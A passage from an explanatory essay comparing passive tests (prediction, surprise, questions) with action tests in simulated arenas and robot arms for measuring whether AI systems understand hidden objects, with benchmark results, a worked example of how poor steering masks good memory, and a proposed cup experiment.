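| Identify an object that is partly hidden or at an odd angle | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Explore a building and answer a question (score out of 100) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Grasp and place objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Generated video helped most when the agent only had to move the camera. With the arm, the gain was two percentage points, or four more successes in 200 trials, and five generators without extra training gave no improvement. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues think the arm benefited less because contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view. The gain also depended on the controller. The same generator that added two points to one controller's success rate raised a weaker one's from 24.0% to 44.7%.

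Better-looking video did not reliably lead to more success. The researchers rated picture quality with two programs trained to match human taste, and some highly rated generators helped the agent little. Success was more strongly related to what they call controllability, or how closely the predicted pictures match what the agent sees after it carries out the action.

This result often helps the case for action tests, but it also supports one kind of passive test. Researchers can measure controllability by comparing predicted and recorded pictures, without letting the generator guide an agent. So a passive score can be related to task success if it measures the right property. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not give their generators a test like IntPhys, so their results don't show whether a generator with a good surprise score would help a robot find a hidden object.

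Similarly, *WorldArena* (2026), another benchmark, reports that the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best picture quality but showed limited gains on measures relevant to robots. *RoboWM-Bench* goes further. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers extract a robot's movements from a generated video and check whether they work when a robot carries them out.

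A model that predicts well may still guide actions poorly, for two reasons. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) points out that small errors can build up when an agent repeatedly acts on its own predictions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, note that a planner tends to seek out situations where the model is too optimistic. If a video model occasionally predicts that a ball will roll through a wall, a planner searching for the quickest way to move the ball will favour those predictions, so a rare error can cause frequent failures.

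Conversely, a model can make poor predictions overall and still be useful if it is accurate about what matters for the task. A robot fetching a ball needs a model that correctly predicts which side of the wall the ball is on, but the model can be wrong about the lighting.

### How much evidence there is

Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, surveyed 160 benchmarks for robots, simulated agents and models that predict or generate video.

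| What the benchmark scores | Number |
|---|---|
| Success when a system acts | 113 |
| Quality of a prediction, generated video or answer, without action | 43 |
| Success when a system acts on a prediction | 4 |

IntPhys, IntPhys 2 and GRASP are among the 43. The four that connect prediction to action are World-in-World, WorldArena, RoboWM-Bench and WorldSimBench. Only 11 of the 160, none of them among these four, directly compare systems that predict before acting with systems that go straight from observation to action.

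Even these four benchmarks provide little evidence of predictive validity. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same models both tests and check whether those that score higher on one also score higher on the other. Testing whether a generator's videos help an agent is useful, but it doesn't show whether the generator's IntPhys score could have predicted the result.

The number of action tests doesn't show that they measure understanding better, because simulator scores still have to be checked against performance in a real kitchen or warehouse. Evidence about hidden objects is especially scarce. Of the four benchmarks that Jena and colleagues list under hidden information and memory, only LIBERO-Mem requires a robot to act on its memory of an object that is out of sight.

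Without such evidence, the case for action tests rests mostly on argument.

### Arguments for action tests

Mecattaf and colleagues argue that action tests resemble the way people will use language models. These models increasingly control other systems, where they have to deal with a messy world and the right action is often unclear. A written question, by contrast, usually comes with a tidy description and one right answer.

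Testing a robot by having it act is useful because a model's answers to questions about physics may not show how well it can handle objects. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe *TriPhysBench* as a benchmark for embodied agents (agents with bodies), but it consists of 410 questions about 200 videos. In one example, the model estimates the speed of a wrist and combines it with the mass of a hand to calculate kinetic energy. A robot doesn't need to do this calculation to hand someone a cup, and doing it correctly doesn't guarantee that the robot can. The best of the six models tested scored 50.38%, but the scores are little help in deciding which model should control a robot.

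But a test can resemble a task without predicting success at it, as Brunswik's example of the wartime depth test showed. Resemblance is a reason to expect that a test will predict success, but researchers still have to measure whether it does.

Another argument for action tests is that they are harder to pass through language alone, because the wording of a prompt in an arena is less likely to reveal what the model has to do. ESI-Bench shows that this protection is incomplete when a model explores but then answers in words. A model given only the question, without pictures, got 36.6% right on average, compared with 42.5% for Gemini with one picture. On counting tasks, a model given only the question got 24.3%, while Gemini got 22.6% by exploring. These counting results contradict Hong and colleagues' own claim that exploring still did much better than such shortcuts on counting.

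Action tests have an advantage over ordinary written questions, but not over every passive test. An agent that has to reach a ball can't pass by guessing a word, though it could find the ball by chance while wandering. Passive tests that use surprise scores or minimal pairs also guard against clues in the wording.

Mecattaf and colleagues also value the variety an arena allows, since a model can't memorise answers to situations that keep changing. But that variety comes from the program that generates the scenes, and the same program can produce new videos or questions. The VET-Bench generator, for example, produces new shell-game videos. ESI-Bench, by contrast, lets models act but has a fixed list of tasks with stored answers.

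Acting adds a kind of variety that a video lacks, because each of the agent's moves changes what it sees next. A memorised series of moves will usually fail if the agent starts somewhere else, but a flexible habit, such as always looking behind walls, can still work.

The most ambitious argument is that part of understanding an object is knowing how to deal with it. Piaget came close to this view when he insisted that an infant must search for a toy in varied ways. Rutar and colleagues describe a related tradition in which perception exists for the sake of action. The psychologist James Gibson called the actions an object makes possible its affordances. These differ between animals, so a full cup has different affordances for a person, who can drink from it, than for a spider, which could drown in it.

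Tucker and Ellis found some experimental support for this connection. They showed people pictures of objects with handles and had them press a left or right button to indicate whether each object was upright. People responded faster when the handle was on the same side as the correct button, even though the handle's position was irrelevant to the question. Seeing an object with a handle seems to prepare the hand to grasp it.

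If this view is right, a system that only watches lacks part of understanding a cup, and a passive test can't detect what is missing. But the handle experiment shows only that action influences how people with hands perceive things. It doesn't show that someone must be able to handle objects to know that a hidden ball still exists. A person who becomes paralysed still knows where the ball went. A defender of the embodied view could answer that this person learned about objects by handling them earlier in life. But that claim is about how people acquire the knowledge, while a test of a machine is meant to find out whether the machine has it now.

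The argument for action tests is stronger for some abilities than for others. Knowing that a cup is easy to lift by its handle is closely tied to action, so it makes sense to test it with action. Object permanence is knowledge about where something is, and a system could show that knowledge by reaching, answering or predicting.

### Arguments against action tests

Action tests are not obviously more natural than watching or answering questions. In Animal-AI, the player is a ball without arms that loses health until it touches a green sphere. Few people or machines will ever face that situation, whereas millions of people ask chatbots questions every day. In Schmuckler's terms, only the response is at all lifelike, and it is limited to moving and turning.

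The best argument for a simulated arena is that it gives researchers control. Hong and colleagues explain that a simulator records exactly which object is inside which container, so they can be sure of the right answer. They can also change one thing at a time. They do not claim that scores in their simulator carry over directly to real robots. Control is a sound reason to use a simulator, but infant researchers give much the same reason for using simple animations.

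For a chat assistant, answering questions is the real task. If someone asks whether a heavy vase will stay on a sloping shelf, they need only a correct answer, and making the assistant steer through a maze would be an artificial test. Yu and colleagues similarly accept picture quality as a proper measure for video models that people use only to make videos. They object only when researchers use picture quality to claim that a model can guide a robot.

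This argument doesn't justify every set of questions. A multiple-choice benchmark can also be unrepresentative of conversation, because people who write to an assistant rarely offer it two options, one of which is correct. They leave out details, describe things badly and ask about unusual objects. The same language model may also answer questions for one customer and control a robot for another, so its developers may need both kinds of test.

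A third objection is that a trained agent can pass an action test by habit, for instance by always going behind walls. Researchers can guard against this by counting only first attempts at unfamiliar tasks, as they often do with animals. The same rule makes sense for questions, since a model may have learned the answers from its training data. Researchers therefore have reason to control what a system trained on in both formats.

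The most serious problem with action tests is that a model can know the answer and still fail because it moves badly. Researchers can make the movement easier, as Hong and colleagues did by replacing motor control with commands such as "pick up", so that failures would reflect poor choices about what to look at rather than an unstable grip. But each simplification also makes the test more like a question. If the model only has to name the right cup and software carries out the movement, there is almost no difference left.

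### How one weak step hides a good memory

Suppose an agent has to see a ball roll behind a wall, remember where it went, plan a route and steer to it. Give each step a chance of success, assuming that the earlier steps went well:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Seeing | 0.9 |
| Remembering | 0.9 |
| Planning | 0.8 |
| Steering | 0.3 |

If the agent can succeed only by completing all four, its overall chance is:

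0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19

The agent finds the ball about 19% of the time, although 90% of the time it remembers where the ball is. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the agent has no object permanence. If its steering were as good as its memory, the score would rise to 58% with no change in what it knew.

A second agent could get the same score for a different reason. Suppose it sees and plans equally well, remembers the ball only half the time, and steers successfully 54% of the time:

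0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.54 ≈ 0.19

Leaving the ball in view reveals the difference, because the agent no longer has to remember it. The first agent would then succeed 21.6% of the time and the second 38.9%. Dividing each agent's score with a hidden ball by its score with a visible one recovers the missing number:

first agent: 0.194 / 0.216 ≈ 0.9

second agent: 0.194 / 0.389 ≈ 0.5

This correction works only if hiding the ball makes no other step harder and agents rarely find the ball by luck. Poor steering lowers the score and also increases the number of trials needed to correct it. With 100 trials of each kind, the plausible range for the first agent's memory would run from about 0.5 to 1, so researchers could not confidently tell a good memory from a mediocre one. If the agent steered successfully 90% of the time, the same number of trials would narrow the range to about 0.7 to 1.

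Passive tests also involve several steps. To answer a question, a model has to see the ball, remember it, understand the wording and answer in the right form. Video-LLaMA's trouble with yes-or-no questions was a similar problem to knowing where a ball is but driving past it.

### The tests side by side

Each test has a shortcut that can raise the score without the relevant understanding, and a handicap that can lower it despite that understanding.

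| Test | Setting | Stimuli | Response | Main shortcut | Main handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piaget's search tasks | Home or laboratory | Real toys and covers | Reaching and lifting | Repeating an earlier action | Planning a reach or holding one back |
| Rotating screen | Small stage | Real box and screen | Looking | Preferring a familiar movement | Not taking in the event |
| IntPhys | Game engine | Matched videos | Prediction error | Noise where two films join | Short stretch of video |
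| Hidden-ball probe of V-JEPA 2 | Animated scene | Video with a strip missing | Predicted features | Always filling in a ball | Visible background around the strip |
| WROP | Animated scene | First half of a video | Generated second half | Pleasing raters with natural motion | Redrawing old footage instead of continuing it |
| PIQA | Text | Goal and two solutions | Choosing one | Wording or memorised pages | No view of the objects |
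| GRASP | Game engine | Video and question | Yes or no | Always giving the same answer | Trouble with yes-or-no questions |
| Animal-AI, trained agents | Simulated arena | Views of balls and walls | Moving at every step | Habit or wandering | Poor steering |
| Animal-AI, language models | Simulated arena | One picture after each script | Short scripts | Exploring until the ball appears | No view while moving |
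| Robot arm | Simulated kitchen | Camera pictures and force readings | Moving a gripper | Skill of a ready-made controller | Judging distance |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Grid games | Colours of cells as text | A few keys | Software built for particular games | Losing earlier reasoning |
| ESI-Bench | Simulated buildings | Views the model chooses | Exploring, then answering | Guessing from the question | Stopping too early |
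| Theory of Space | Simulated rooms | Views or descriptions | Exploring, then answering | Guessing a likely direction or distance | Unsystematic exploring |
| World-in-World | Simulated homes and robot arm | Camera views and generated video | Moving, answering or grasping | Skill of the basic controller | Predicting contact |

The shortcuts and handicaps in passive and action tests partly overlap. In action tests, Piaget's infants and trained agents can both repeat an old habit, and both may have trouble controlling their movements. But V-JEPA, which watches, and the language models in Animal-AI, which act, can both fail because the important moment is missing from their input.

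Knowing that a test requires action gives researchers only a rough idea of what might go wrong with it. They learn more by looking at what input the system receives, what it has to do, and what a version of the test without the hidden object would look like.

### One hidden ball, three kinds of response

Comparing different tests can't show whether acting itself matters, because the scenes, systems and scoring also differ. A better experiment would keep the scene the same and change only the kind of response required. Warrier and colleagues' AutumnBench comes closest because it uses three kinds of test in each small world, but it has no matching tests in which everything is visible.

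In such an experiment, a ball could go under one of two identical opaque cups in a simulated room. In half of the scenes, the cups then swap places. In the other half, they slide apart and return to where they started. A system that always picks the place where it last saw the ball will be right half the time, the same as guessing. In the control scenes, the cups are clear and the ball stays in view.

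| Response | What happens after the cups stop | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The model says whether the ball is on the left or right | Naming the right cup |
| Surprise | One cup rises, with the ball under it in one video and no ball in the other | A higher surprise score for the impossible video |
| Action | The agent, which has stood still until now, goes to a cup | Touching the right cup first |

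In the surprise test, researchers should film every ending in a single take, to avoid the kind of noise that IntPhys had at a cut. They should also use each ending equally often as the possible and the impossible one, so that a system gains nothing by rating every ball as surprising. In the action test, they should record how often the agent fails to reach either cup.

The next table gives invented results for four systems. Each pair of numbers shows the percentage correct with clear cups, then with opaque cups.

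| System | Question | Surprise | Action | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 / 95 | 96 / 93 | 40 / 38 | Keeps track of the ball but steers badly |
| B | 98 / 51 | 96 / 50 | 90 / 46 | Loses the hidden ball |
| C | 98 / 95 | 96 / 94 | 90 / 47 | Keeps track of the ball but doesn't use this when it moves |
| D | 55 / 52 | 96 / 93 | 90 / 86 | Keeps track of the ball but can't handle the question |

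Without clear cups, an action test would make A look worse than B, even though only A keeps track of the ball, and a question would make D look as bad as B.

System C matters most to the dispute. It answers correctly, reacts to impossible events and can steer, but it goes to the wrong cup. Infants who look at one place and reach for another may be similar. If many machines were like C, action tests would detect a failure that passive tests miss, and anyone building a robot would need them. A passive test with a good control would be easier to run and would reveal nearly as much about object permanence if most machines were like A, B or D.

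Few current systems could take all three versions without help. A language model can answer questions and write commands, but if it doesn't predict video, researchers would have to ask it how surprising an ending is, which makes the surprise test another question-answering test. A video predictor provides a surprise score directly but needs other software to answer or move, as in World-in-World. That software has its own abilities, so researchers would also have to test it without the predictor.

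The same experiment could supply some of the missing evidence on predictive validity. Researchers could give a group of models all three versions, then have each model control a robot that fetches parts from closed bins, and see which score best predicts success. They would need a fairly large group, because with ten models, even a correlation of 0.6 between test scores and the robot's success would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.
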